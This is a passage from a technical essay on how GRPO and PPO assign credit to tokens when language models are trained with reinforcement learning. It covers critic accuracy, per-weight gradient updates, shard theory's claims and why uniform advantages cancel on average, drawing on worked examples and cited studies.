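GRPO gives all three tokens $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. PPO at $\lambda = 1$ subtracts the prediction before each token from the final score, so the afterword gets nothing, because success was already certain when the model wrote it. The filler gets as much as the key step, because at $\lambda = 1$ a token's signal includes everything that happened after it. At $\lambda = 0$, only the key step gets any signal. Values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 give the filler $0.75\lambda$, or about 0.71 at $\lambda = 0.95$.

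On this one rollout, GRPO strengthens every token that came before the reward, as the precedence version describes. This is like Udell's 30-second rule, but with a window as long as the response and no filter for background activity. PPO at $\lambda = 0$ does what the responsibility version requires. If the key step had gone wrong, GRPO would have put −0.25 on all three tokens. Over many rollouts, such penalties may or may not cancel the filler's undeserved gains.

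PPO's better result, singling out the key step at $\lambda = 0$, depends on an accurate critic. Suppose the critic wrongly predicts 0.45 after the filler, perhaps because the phrase often appears in good solutions. At $\lambda = 0$, the filler then gets $0.45 - 0.25 = 0.20$ and the key step only 0.55. The filler gets that 0.20 in failed rollouts as well, so PPO will keep strengthening it until the critic's training corrects the prediction. At $\lambda = 1$, the same mistake lowers the key step's signal to 0.55 but leaves the filler's unchanged. The mistaken prediction is only a baseline in this case, so it does not alter the average gradient.

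### How accurate critics are

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) measured a critic's accuracy directly. Its experiments date from 2024 and used small models, but the method is still instructive. A language model can continue a response from any point if it is given the text up to that point. *VinePPO* sampled 256 continuations from each step of a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to competition mathematics problems, and took their average score as the true value of that step.

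Early in training, few of the critic's predictions were within 0.05 of the true value, and the share rose only to about 65%. When five possible next steps were sampled from the same point, the critic gave the best one the highest score barely more often than the 20% expected from random guessing, for most of training. Its average error was 0.11. Using GRPO's group mean as the prediction for every step would have given an error of 0.15, so the critic was not much better than ignoring the steps. Its predictions were also worse later in a solution, perhaps because later steps are more varied and less like its training data.

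Explained variance, the usual check on a critic, would not have revealed any of this. It measures the share of the variation in scores that the critic's predictions account for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. It was probably high because much of the variation in scores comes from some problems being harder than others. A critic can then predict scores well by identifying hard problems, even if it cannot distinguish which step of a solution mattered.

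*VinePPO* found that most steps in its data had an advantage at or near zero, meaning they barely changed the chance of solving the problem. In one example, the model starts with a 40% chance of solving a problem about complex numbers. Expanding the product raises the chance to 100%, and the other four steps leave it unchanged. This real solution follows the same pattern as the three-token example.

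Kazemnejad and colleagues measured the benefit of more accurate credit assignment by replacing PPO's critic with the average score of nine new continuations from each step. Accuracy on the mathematics problems reached 46.0%, compared with 42.8% for ordinary PPO and 36.4% for GRPO. Each training iteration took up to twice as long, but the new method matched PPO's best result in about two-thirds of the time. PPO's clear lead over GRPO suggests that a critic can improve training even if it often fails to identify the best step.

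By 2026 researchers were trying to build better critics. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that the usual design is inadequate because it must produce a prediction in one pass through the network, while judging a half-finished proof may take many steps of reasoning. They trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size, to predict how often one fixed model would succeed. Larger critics were not reliably more accurate, and results at every size varied sharply with the random seed.

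Their alternative is a generative critic, a language model that writes out its reasoning about a partial solution and then scores it from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the size of the model being trained and that model's recent average score, because a strong model may fix a flawed solution that a weak one would abandon. The researchers trained the critic first on examples of such reasoning written by GPT-5, and then with reinforcement learning that gave more reward the closer its prediction came to the actual result. General ability was not enough for this task, since GPT-5, prompted with the same information, had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the much smaller trained critic.

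The generative critic picked the best of eight candidate steps 33.2% of the time, compared with 20.4% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for random guessing. In full training runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, the average score over six mathematics benchmarks was 51.90% with the generative critic, 50.39% with an ordinary one and 50.22% with GRPO. Training with the generative critic required about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as standard PPO. Shan and colleagues found that the gain held up over repeated runs, but it was small given how much better the critic was.

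A critic can also go wrong because of the data it learns from. Developers often exclude responses that hit the length limit before finishing, since their low scores may only reflect the missing ending. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) tested excluding them from both the policy's and the critic's training, and the critic learned to predict the reward of finished responses only. Finished responses improved, but the share of unfinished ones climbed towards 100% because nothing in the signal discouraged the model from exceeding the limit. Keeping unfinished responses in the critic's data worked much better. Together with two other fixes, it raised the best score relative to PPO by 14.89% on a coding benchmark and 2.28% on a mathematics one, though with only one run per method on each task. *T1* addresses a related problem at the start of training, when an untrained critic's predictions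 can be so poor that subtracting them adds noise. It trains the critic for a full pass through the data before the policy takes its first step.

How useful a critic is depends partly on the number of rollouts in each step. Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better with small batches. On short mathematics problems, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic at about 1,000 rollouts per batch, and matched versions that relied on it less at about 250 to 1,000. On long terminal tasks, GRPO needed about 2,000 rollouts per batch to match PPO. Larger batches average away much of GRPO's noise, but they cannot remove the critic's errors. The comparison may favor PPO, because its critics were given information hidden from the policy, including the reference answers to the mathematics problems.

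Very long tasks seem to favour critics more strongly. *Odysseus* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with image input to play games lasting more than 100 turns. In a controlled test on one difficult scenario, PPO with a learned critic improved much more, and more steadily, than any critic-free method. Only one of the four GRPO variants improved noticeably.

### What developers use

Wei and colleagues report that most open-source developers gave up critics after DeepSeek-R1 to save memory, keep their code simple and avoid unreliable predictions, but that interest in critics is now returning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* also found in its survey that critic-free methods dominate.

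*MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's June 2026 report on a model with a trillion parameters, describes training with a modified GRPO in which a response's advantage is "shared across all tokens". The published objective has no KL penalty and gives every token in a batch equal weight, regardless of response length. Microsoft AI adjusts the upper clipping limit during training to keep the model's choices from becoming too predictable or too random. It also discards problems on which almost all the sampled responses succeed or almost all fail, since those groups of responses provide little signal.

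The reward in that system combines several components into one number. One component lowers the score for each non-English word in the model's reasoning, and another penalises length. A single foreign word therefore lowers the signal on every token of the response, including the correct algebra before it, even though the system can detect exactly where that word occurred.

PPO also remains in use, as *T1* shows. Zhang says PPO was used to train InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Claude on human preferences. The companies behind the leading closed models publish little about their current training algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether every token in a rollout gets the same signal when those models are trained.

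### Methods that give finer credit

Zhang describes many ways to divide the credit more finely. Some, like VinePPO, sample new continuations from points inside a response, either at the boundaries between segments of reasoning or along a tree of alternative continuations. Process reward models score each step of a solution, and developers can train them on human labels or on how often continuations from a step succeed. Other methods remove or replace a step and measure the effect on the outcome. One of these gives each segment its Shapley value, the average difference it makes when added to every possible combination of the others. Hindsight methods use the known result to judge earlier actions, and hybrids of GRPO with distillation, which Shen and colleagues survey, add a teacher model's signal on every token. A process reward model or a critic predicts which steps go with success, and Zhang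 warns against treating such a prediction as a step's causal contribution unless someone has checked it by rerunning the task from that step.

*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) adds finer credit assignment to GRPO. A separate language model writes a list of criteria for each task, marks each rollout against them and cites the steps responsible for each pass or fail. GRPO turns the marks into one advantage per rollout as usual. DRACO then redistributes that advantage within the rollout, mostly to steps cited for passes if the rollout was above average and mostly to steps cited for failures if it was below average. The total advantage stays the same, and no step gets an advantage of the opposite sign to its rollout's.

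On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks across several apps, the full method completed 85.3% of the standard test tasks, compared with 82.1% when every step got the same advantage. On a harder set, it completed 61.5%, compared with 59.3%. The benefit was less consistent when the criteria were fixed in advance instead of written for each task. Finer credit then raised the standard result from 81.1% to 81.9% but lowered the harder one from 60.5% to 59.4%.

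## Which computations inside the network the update strengthens

Backpropagation turns each token's signal, which comes from GRPO's group average or PPO's critic, into a change for each weight in the network. Because this rule is exact, we can check it against Turner's original phrase, that reward reinforces antecedent computations. Within a single layer, a good part of that phrase is literally true of a language model.

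### The weight change in one layer

Language models consist largely of linear layers. Each layer receives the activations $h_1, h_2, \dots$ of the units that feed it and computes weighted sums of them:

$$z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\, h_j$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ affects the sampled token only through $z_i$, and a small increase $\varepsilon$ in the weight raises $z_i$ by $\varepsilon h_j$. Let the error signal $\delta_i$ be the rate at which the token's log-probability rises with $z_i$. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weight is $\delta_i h_j$. With step size $\eta$, the token's contribution to the weight change is

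$$\Delta W_{ij} = \eta\, A_t\, \delta_i\, h_j$$

or advantage × error signal × incoming activation. If unit $j$ was silent, $h_j$ is zero and its outgoing weights stay where they were, however large the reward. This is the literal core of shard theory's claim.

In the last layer, the sums $z_i$ are scores for the possible next tokens, and the network converts them into probabilities $p_i$. The error signal is $1 - p_i$ for the sampled token and $-p_i$ for each of the others. Grosse and Ba compare the resulting update with the one for supervised classification in *CSC421/2516 Lecture 20*. The supervised update is the same except that it uses the correct label in place of the sampled one and does not multiply by a reward.

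Suppose the policy is partway through a solution and gives "wait" a probability of 0.2, "so" 0.7 and "hence" 0.1. The program draws "wait", the solution turns out to be correct, and the advantage is 1. Three units feed the last layer. One responds to doubt about a sign, one to a formal tone and one to geometry, which hasn't come up in this solution. With a step size of 1 for simplicity, the weights change as follows.

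| Incoming unit | Activation | Weight to "wait" | Weight to "so" | Weight to "hence" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about a sign | 2 | +1.6 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| Formal tone | 1 | +0.8 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Geometry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formal-tone unit gains influence over "wait" even though formality may not have affected the choice. The formula doesn't include the old weights, so an active unit with no previous connection to "wait" gains one.

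The update to a unit's incoming weights depends instead on the unit's own error signal. To compute this signal, backpropagation takes the error signal of each unit that this one feeds into, multiplies it by the connecting weight, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum by the slope of the unit's activation function. If the doubt unit was raising the probability of "wait", its error signal is positive and the update makes it respond more strongly to the same input. If the formal-tone unit had no effect on any of the three tokens, its error signal is zero and the update doesn't make it easier to activate. A unit that had been making "wait" less likely would become less active, despite the reward.

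So one update partly fits both the precedence and responsibility versions. Every active unit gains some influence over the sampled token, even if, like the diner's humming, it didn't help. But a unit becomes easier to activate only if it was already helping to produce that token.

In practice, the exemption for silent units covers few weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step of GRPO training. This is because a step averages over many thousands of tokens, and hardly any unit is silent on all of them.

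The optimizer also changes the relative sizes of the weight updates. Most developers use Adam or its variant AdamW, which divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its past gradients. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) points out that this enlarges the steps of weights whose gradients have been small. A weight from a rarely active unit may then move about as far as one from an often active unit. The three-factor formula gives the exact gradient, but it gives the actual step only under plain gradient descent. The paper found plain gradient descent competitive with AdamW for both GRPO and PPO.

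### Williams's "characteristic eligibility"

The idea that reward multiplies a record of earlier activity is thirty years older than Turner's essay. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) defined a weight's "characteristic eligibility" (the "CE" in REINFORCE) as the derivative of the log-probability of a unit's output with respect to that weight. For a simple unit that outputs 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the eligibility of a weight is $(y - p)x$, where $y$ is the unit's actual output and $x$ is its input.

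Williams noted that a network could keep a running total of eligibility for each weight as it operates, without any information about the reward. When the reward arrives, the algorithm subtracts a baseline from it and multiplies each total by the difference. This is a precise version of the "antecedent-computation-reinforcer" idea, since everything except the multiplier is fixed before the reward arrives.

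Eligibility is a property of a single weight, though, and one weight may take part in many computations. Eligibility can also be negative. In the table, the weight from the doubt unit to "so" has negative eligibility, which means a positive reward lowers that weight. A positive reward can therefore weaken some of the connections in a computation that was active before it.

### Influence on the token, not on the reward

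The error signal $\delta_i$ measures how a unit affected the sampled token, not how that token affected the answer. In the 10,000-token solution that starts with a useless substitution, backpropagation identifies the units that produced the substitution just as well as the units behind the working argument. If the substitution and the argument get the same positive advantage, the update strengthens both sets of units. This falls short of the responsibility version, because backpropagation credits units only for producing the text, and any information about usefulness has to come from the advantage.

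Even for the text, a derivative measures responsibility imperfectly. It gives the effect of a tiny change in a unit's activity, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing the unit. If two circuits each suffice to produce the right digit, a small change in either may make almost no difference, so neither gets much credit even though the digit depended on having at least one.

Redundancy like this usually makes the model confident, and confidence shrinks the gradient whatever its source. When the sampled token had a probability of 0.2, its error signal in the last layer was 0.8. At a probability of 0.99, it would have been 0.01, or 80 times smaller. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that at every layer, the size of a token's gradient with respect to the activations lies between two bounds proportional to $1 -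 p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, provided no layer shrinks or stretches signals without limit. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles with GRPO, the gradient over all the weights was also roughly proportional to $1 - p$.

A policy gradient does very little to strengthen a step the model was almost certain to take, whereas in the pizza story the reward strengthens even near-reflexes. The gradient mostly changes the computations behind choices where the model might have chosen differently. The same is true of penalties. A bad habit that the model follows with near certainty is therefore hard to remove, because each failure produces a small gradient and the model rarely samples an alternative.

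The $1 - p$ rule holds best when the rollouts come from the current policy. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) tracked GRPO gradients as the training data became more out of date. As the data aged, clipping removed most of the contribution from unlikely tokens, and likely tokens came to dominate the gradient.

### New computations and shared weights

Turner allowed in a November 2022 correction that a reward might connect two existing representations into a new circuit. This can happen because, in the layer formula, the change in a weight doesn't depend on the weight's current value. If unit $j$ was active and unit $i$ influenced the token, a connection between them can grow from zero. The update can also make a silent unit active. The unit's outgoing weights stay the same, but its incoming weights change if slightly more activity would have made the token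 more likely and its activation function isn't flat at that point.

Over enough steps, such changes can build computations that the starting network did not contain. We know this because pretraining builds all of a language model's circuits by gradient steps from random weights. A commenter on *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, a forum post about reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, makes the same point with AlphaZero, which learned superhuman board play by reinforcement learning with no prior knowledge. The update rule still favours existing computations, because they are already active and already influence the output.

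The formula also makes Turner's footnote about the neural tangent kernel, with its dot product of two gradients, more concrete. For the weights of a single layer at two token positions, the gradients are $\delta_i h_j$ and $\delta'_i h'_j$, and their dot product separates into two factors:

$$\sum_{i,j} \delta_i h_j\, \delta'_i h'_j \;=\; (\delta \cdot \delta')\,(h \cdot h')$$

Training in one context therefore affects another, through this layer, to the extent that the same units are active in both and the two tokens depend on the layer's output in similar ways. This is fairly good support for the premise that a strengthened computation becomes more likely to run in similar internal states. Training in other contexts can even change a token's probability more than training on that token directly. When Yang and colleagues updated only tokens with a probability below 0.25, the probabilities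 of high-probability tokens changed more than when they updated the high-probability tokens themselves.

### Written thoughts are actions

In Turner's pizza story, credit assignment works the same way for thoughts and movements, but in a language model, how a thought gets credit depends on whether the model writes it down.

A model asked to multiply 17 by 24 may write "340 + 68" before giving 408, or it may give 408 at once. The written step is made of sampled tokens, so it is an action and receives an advantage directly. If another rollout writes "425 − 17" instead, the rewards can favour one method over the other. When the model gives 408 at once, some internal computation still does the multiplication, but it receives credit only through the tokens it influences. If the model is almost certain of 408, that computation receives very little credit.

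In a standard language model, the only randomness that training relies on is in the choice of tokens. Williams described this arrangement in 1992 as a network with random output units and deterministic hidden units. A REINFORCE network can also have random hidden units, and training can then use the reward to evaluate each hidden unit's random outputs. A standard language model computes the same thing each time it is given the same text, so training can compare two written thoughts that follow that text, but not two alternative internal computations on it.

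Written and unwritten thoughts also differ in how they can get undeserved credit. Under GRPO, a written aside that affected nothing afterwards gets the same advantage as the decisive step, as in the precedence version. An unwritten computation that affected no token has an error signal of zero, so the update doesn't make it easier to activate. Credit for unwritten thoughts is therefore more selective, but the selection is for influence on the text.

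Backpropagation also doesn't measure how a written thought helped the rest of the solution. Once the program samples a token, that token is a fixed input to later steps, and no derivative passes back through the sampling step. If writing "340 + 68" made the right answer more likely, that benefit affects the policy only through the rewards.

### How attention carries the signal back

Computations that the model doesn't write out can still affect text it writes much later. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to read internal states from earlier positions while computing the current token. At token 100, a model might compute that a variable is negative without writing it down. At token 6,200, attention may retrieve that information and help the model write the correct sign.

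Backpropagation follows the same connections in reverse, so the signal on token 6,200 reaches the computation at token 100. In general, the signal on an internal state $h_t$ at position $t$ collects contributions from every token that the state influenced:

$$\hat\lambda_t = \sum_{k \ge t} A_k\, \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\partial h_t}$$

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so the gradient signal reaching a hidden state is that advantage times the state's effect on the log-probability of everything written from that point on. An early computation that shapes many later tokens can receive a large signal even if the token at its own position is a comma.

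*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) argues that this backward signal explains why PPO and GRPO work as well as they do. The paper compares the signal with the value gradient, the rate at which expected reward changes with the internal state. If the two are close, backpropagation already performs a kind of credit assignment for reward, and GRPO needs no critic to supply it.

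Their argument begins with an idealised model whose outputs are continuous numbers with added noise and whose reward varies smoothly with them. In that setting, derivatives can pass through the outputs, and the backward signal equals the value gradient on average. Real tokens are discrete, so the path from an internal state through the sampled token to later states is missing, and only the path through attention remains. They bound the size of the missing part at each position by $C\sqrt{H_t / \log |V|}$, where $H_t$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution (a measure of the model's uncertainty), $|V|$ is the number of possible tokens and $C$ is a constant. Pretrained models are confident about most tokens, so the missing part should usually be small.

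The bound is small where the model is confident, but the token's own error signal is also close to zero there, by the $1 - p$ rule. The bound is weakest where the model might go either way, as when it decides whether to try a substitution, and at those points the choice of token can determine success. The paper's notation also mistakenly traces the signal between final-layer states. In a standard transformer, later positions read only the lower-layer states of earlier positions, so the argument has to apply to those.

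Asadulaev and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 20 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The prompt contained one of four labels, and the reward was the probability the model gave to the matching answer token. Because this reward is differentiable, they could calculate the true value gradient and compare it with the signal from GRPO. They predicted the benefit of training from each checkpoint by multiplying the usable part of the signal by the remaining headroom. The predicted benefit is low when the model almost never succeeds or almost always does.

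The predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the actual gains, averaged over runs of 10 to 30 updates. Adding the checkpoint's initial reward to the prediction gave a correlation of about 0.73 with its final reward. The authors describe the set-up as partly toy-like. Because the answer is only one token, the set-up also doesn't show how credit travels back through thousands of sampled tokens, which is what the hypothesis most needs to explain. Backpropagation guarantees that attention carries a signal to earlier computations, but it remains a conjecture that this signal approximates the value gradient in a long solution.

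### Where the changes land

If reward mainly strengthens existing circuits, we might expect training to leave most of the network unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* reported sparse changes that seemed to show this. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, 86% of weights were unchanged after training, whereas supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given responses, left only 6–15% unchanged in the models examined. The changed weights were spread over nearly all layers. Repeating the training with the other weights frozen produced almost the same model.

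Later work traced much of this sparsity to rounding. Training systems usually store a 32-bit master copy of the weights and run the network on a 16-bit copy. Rounding hides any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the weights in the 16-bit copy stayed the same from one step to the next, while the master copy kept changing because nearly all the gradients were non-zero.

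Weight changes that disappear when the weights are rounded to bf16 can still greatly affect a model's accuracy. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, gave a model 64 logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. When the unrounded weights generated the responses, accuracy rose from 17% to 84% after one training step. It was still 19% after three steps when the rounded copy generated them. Tiny changes spread across the network can therefore produce a large change in behaviour, without a small subnetwork being responsible.

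Rounding also makes it less clear which computations count as "antecedent". The rounded copy generates the rollouts, and in Gao and Gao's experiments it lagged 50–150 steps behind the master. The training system computes the gradient from the copy's computations but applies it to the master, whose computations may differ.

Rounding may be only part of the explanation. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. In one middle layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with roughly 0.43 expected by chance. The extra overlap disappeared when the researchers rotated parts of the network without changing its outputs. They conclude that the layout of the pretrained weights steers the updates, mostly away from the directions in which those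 weights are largest.

This fits the idea that learning builds on what is already there. It gives less support to the idea that each reward strengthens the particular circuits behind a success, since training on mathematics and programming might then change more distinct sets of weights. Rounding could also cause some of the overlap, because small weights need smaller changes to cross the threshold and would show up as changed in every run.

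The rank of the weight changes provides further evidence. A rank-1 change to a layer adds one pattern to the output in proportion to how strongly one pattern is present in the input. Each token's contribution $A_t\, \delta_i h_j$ has this form, but a sum over millions of tokens could have as many independent directions as the layer allows. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the largest rank-1 part of each layer's change and scaled it up to the size of the whole change. The resulting models reached on average 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy. That ratio includes problems the starting model could already solve, so it somewhat overstates how much of the training gain the method recovers. Still, supervised fine-tuning and distillation did not show the same result, and *You Only Need Minimal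 RLVR Training* (2026) also found that rank-1 reconstructions closely match trained checkpoints in several models.

The small-subnetworks study reported that updates had nearly full rank, above 99% of the maximum. The two findings are compatible, because a simple count of an update's directions includes those that contribute almost nothing to it. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) illustrates this with updates from other kinds of fine-tuning. By that count, several had 97% of full rank, close to the 99.6% of random noise. On a measure that gives more weight to the largest directions, the updates scored 78–94% below noise.

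Mishra and colleagues report that GRPO's gradient has an effective rank of about 2. They stacked the gradients from the 2, 4 or 8 rollouts in a group and measured how many distinct directions the stack contained, out of a possible 2, 3 or 7 respectively. The result means that rollouts for one prompt push the weights in similar directions, but it does not show the rank of the final change to a layer.

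Training would produce a low-rank change if it strengthened a disposition the model already had, such as checking its work. The change could equally be a new connection from an existing pattern to an existing response. A commenter on the forum post suggests that the low rank may also be temporary, because training first uses the few directions that affect reward most and would need others once those are used up.

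Studies of internal features give more direct evidence about which computations are strengthened. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* followed the same features through GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that about ten changed substantially. Those that grew mostly responded to arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and the boundaries between steps. When only answers in the required format counted, artificially adding the same features to the untrained model raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. Short training had thus mainly amplified ways of presenting an answer that the model already had before the first reward. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) likewise found that training a single vector to add to one layer's activations recovers a substantial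 part of the gain from training every weight.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports that training small models on Tic-Tac-Toe with GRPO neither added nor removed information about the game's concepts, but changed which features dominated in the middle layers. The researchers read the network only at the end of the prompt, so they could have missed computations that arise during written reasoning. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) examined attention heads every 100 training steps. Some heads became important early in GRPO training and later dropped out, which resembles Udell's prediction that stray reinforcement fades. The final set of important heads was small in Qwen models, and the paper concludes that GRPO mainly re-optimises existing pathways. The changes were broader in Llama-3.2, perhaps because it was weaker to begin with and had fewer useful circuits to sharpen.

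These studies compare checkpoints, so they show which features grew but not why. A direct test would record which features were active in rewarded rollouts and check whether they grew more than inactive features. It could also distinguish features that helped produce the rewarded text from those that were merely active. The layer formula predicts that the former should become easier to activate, while the latter should gain influence over the text without becoming easier to activate.

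## Whether equal signals to all tokens amount to equal credit

GRPO puts the same signal on every token of a rollout, but over the many thousands of rollouts used in training, a token that makes no difference to the score gets, on average, no push in either direction. Mishra and colleagues write that when a single correct step earns the reward, GRPO reinforces the preamble and filler around it equally. This is true of one rollout, but not of the average over training. GRPO therefore comes much closer to the responsibility version of shard theory's claim than one would expect from its uniform signal.

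### Two fillers and four rollouts

Without its afterword, the earlier three-token example has a filler followed by a key step that the model gets right with probability 1/4. Suppose the filler is either A or B, each with probability 1/2, and neither affects the key step. GRPO samples four rollouts: (A, right), (A, wrong), (B, wrong) and (B, wrong). The mean score is 0.25, so without division by the standard deviation, the successful rollout has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25.

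For a token with probability $p$, the gradient on its last-layer score, or logit, is $1-p$ when the model samples it and $-p$ when the model samples another token. Multiplying this gradient by the advantage gives each rollout's contribution to the update.

| Rollout | Advantage | Push on filler A's logit | Push on the right step's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 0.75 | +0.375 | +0.5625 |
| A, wrong | −0.25 | −0.125 | +0.0625 |
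| B, wrong | −0.25 | +0.125 | +0.0625 |
| B, wrong | −0.25 | +0.125 | +0.0625 |
| Mean | 0 | +0.125 | +0.1875 |

This group makes filler A more likely, by two-thirds as much as the key step, but only by chance, because its one success happened to open with A. If the success had opened with B and one of the failures with A instead, filler A would have become less likely by the same amount. Over all the groups of four that the model could produce, the mean push on filler A is exactly zero, while the mean push on the right key step is about 0.141.

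### Why the average push is zero

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, prove the general result for large groups. Take the token at position $t$, and average over everything the model might write after it. The average score is then $V(s_{t+1})$, the chance of success just after the token. GRPO subtracts the prompt's overall chance of success, $V(x)$, and the difference splits into two parts:

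$$V(s_{t+1}) - V(x) \;=\; \big[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big] + \big[V(s_t) - V(x)\big]$$

The first bracket is the token's own advantage. The second depends only on the text before the token, so it drops out on average, as any baseline does. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - V(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[(V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\big]$$

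The left side uses GRPO's uniform signal, and the right side uses the signal PPO would compute with a perfect critic and $\lambda = 0$. The two algorithms can assign different signals to every token of a particular rollout and still take the same step on average. Mishra and colleagues themselves prove the fact about baselines needed to show that the inference about filler does not follow.

Sampling is a randomised experiment. Given the same text so far, the model picks A or B by chance, so if rollouts that continue with A and rollouts that continue with B differ in success rate over many samples, the difference must be an effect of that choice. This effect includes whatever the current policy does afterwards. The word "wait" does not itself correct any errors, but if the model tends to recheck its algebra after writing it, then "wait" raises the chance of success and receives credit.

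The averaging also works without a group. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) shows that one rollout, with one score on all its tokens, gives the right gradient on average if the baseline was fixed beforehand, for instance as the mean reward of earlier rollouts. A and B are then compared over the course of training rather than within one batch.

*CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the true advantages of all the tokens in a rollout sum to $R - V(x)$. In the example, the filler has a credit of 0, and the key step has a credit of 0.75 in a success and −0.25 in a failure. GRPO therefore gives each token the whole rollout's credit, which is the token's own credit plus that of all the others. The other tokens' credit averages out of the gradient, but it adds noise in any finite batch.

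### What finite batches, scaling and clipping add

The noise from a single group is large. In the example, the push on filler A from one group of four has a standard deviation of about 0.094, compared with a mean push of 0.141 on the key step. After 100 groups, if the policy has hardly changed, the average push on the filler will typically be within 0.01 of zero, while the average on the key step will still be near 0.141. The total push on the key step grows in proportion to the number of groups, while the typical size of the total on the filler grows only with the square root of that number. Some accidental drift therefore remains, much like the tic that Udell expected stray reinforcement to leave.

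A response of 10,000 tokens has many more places for accidents. Wei and colleagues describe the problem with a noise scale $\nu$, the variance of a method's gradient divided by the squared length of its mean. If the average gradient points the right way, the expected cosine between a batch's gradient and the true one is roughly $1/\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}$, where $B$ is the number of rollouts. In a simulated running task, they found that GRPO's $\nu$ rose from 144 with 5 actions per episode to 4,032 with 200. At the higher figure, a batch of 1,024 rollouts would give a cosine of about 0.45, so most of the step would be noise.

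The mean score of a small group is also an imprecise baseline. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that a mean of 4 to 16 scores falls below the true expected reward in about half of groups, which inflates every advantage in those groups. These errors add noise without changing the average gradient, although the paper treats them as a bias. The mean is too high in the other half of groups, and the scores of the other rollouts cannot depend on which tokens a given rollout contains.

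Including each rollout in its own group's mean shrinks the average gradient to $(G-1)/G$ of its exact value, so the key step's mean push is 0.141 rather than 0.1875. The sampled group above gave 0.1875 by coincidence. The shrinkage is the same for every token, so it acts like a slightly smaller step size. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) notes that RLOO avoids it by leaving each rollout out of its own baseline.

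If scores are 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation changes how much a prompt counts but not which of its tokens are favoured, because a signal with only two possible values is always a rescaled and shifted copy of the score. With graded scores, the division can also change the direction of the update. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* studied models that had to state a probability for an uncertain event. The division weighted cases where the event happened differently from cases where it did not, by an amount that depended on the spread of the model's own predictions, and the models became overconfident. A token that has no effect on the score still gets no push on average, however GRPO scales the advantage, because the token's presence is unrelated to the advantage.

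Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step from a fresh batch, because no probability has moved yet. If the developer takes several steps on the batch, the later ones reuse the same chance pairings of tokens and rewards, and without clipping they would keep raising the probability of filler A in the example. With a threshold of 0.2, the successful rollout stops contributing to the gradient once A's probability passes 0.6, and the two rollouts with B stop once B's falls below 0.4. Only (A, wrong) still contributes, and it lowers A's probability. Clipping therefore limits how much one unlucky batch can change the probability of an irrelevant token.

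Among common settings, only the length weighting in GRPO's original objective gives irrelevant tokens a nonzero average update. Suppose a solution is nearly certain to succeed, and the model can either stop or add a pointless paragraph. The score is the same either way, but the shorter version gets more weight per token, so training favours stopping. If the solution is nearly certain to fail, the same weighting favours adding the paragraph.

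### The cancellation hypothesis

In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the log-probability of every token in a batch before and after a single GRPO update, using models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Nearly half of the tokens moved against their rollout's sign, becoming less likely in a successful rollout or more likely in a failed one. Successful and failed rollouts had very similar shares of tokens that became more likely, and the changes were similar in size. When they trained on the successful rollouts alone, most of this disappeared.

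Filler A in the rollout (A, wrong) is a small case of the same thing. Its own rollout pushed it down by 0.125, and the other three together pushed it up by more. In general, the change in one token's log-probability is a sum over the whole batch:

$$\Delta \log p_j \;\approx\; \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j \lVert g_j \rVert^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} A_k\, g_j \cdot g_k\Big)$$

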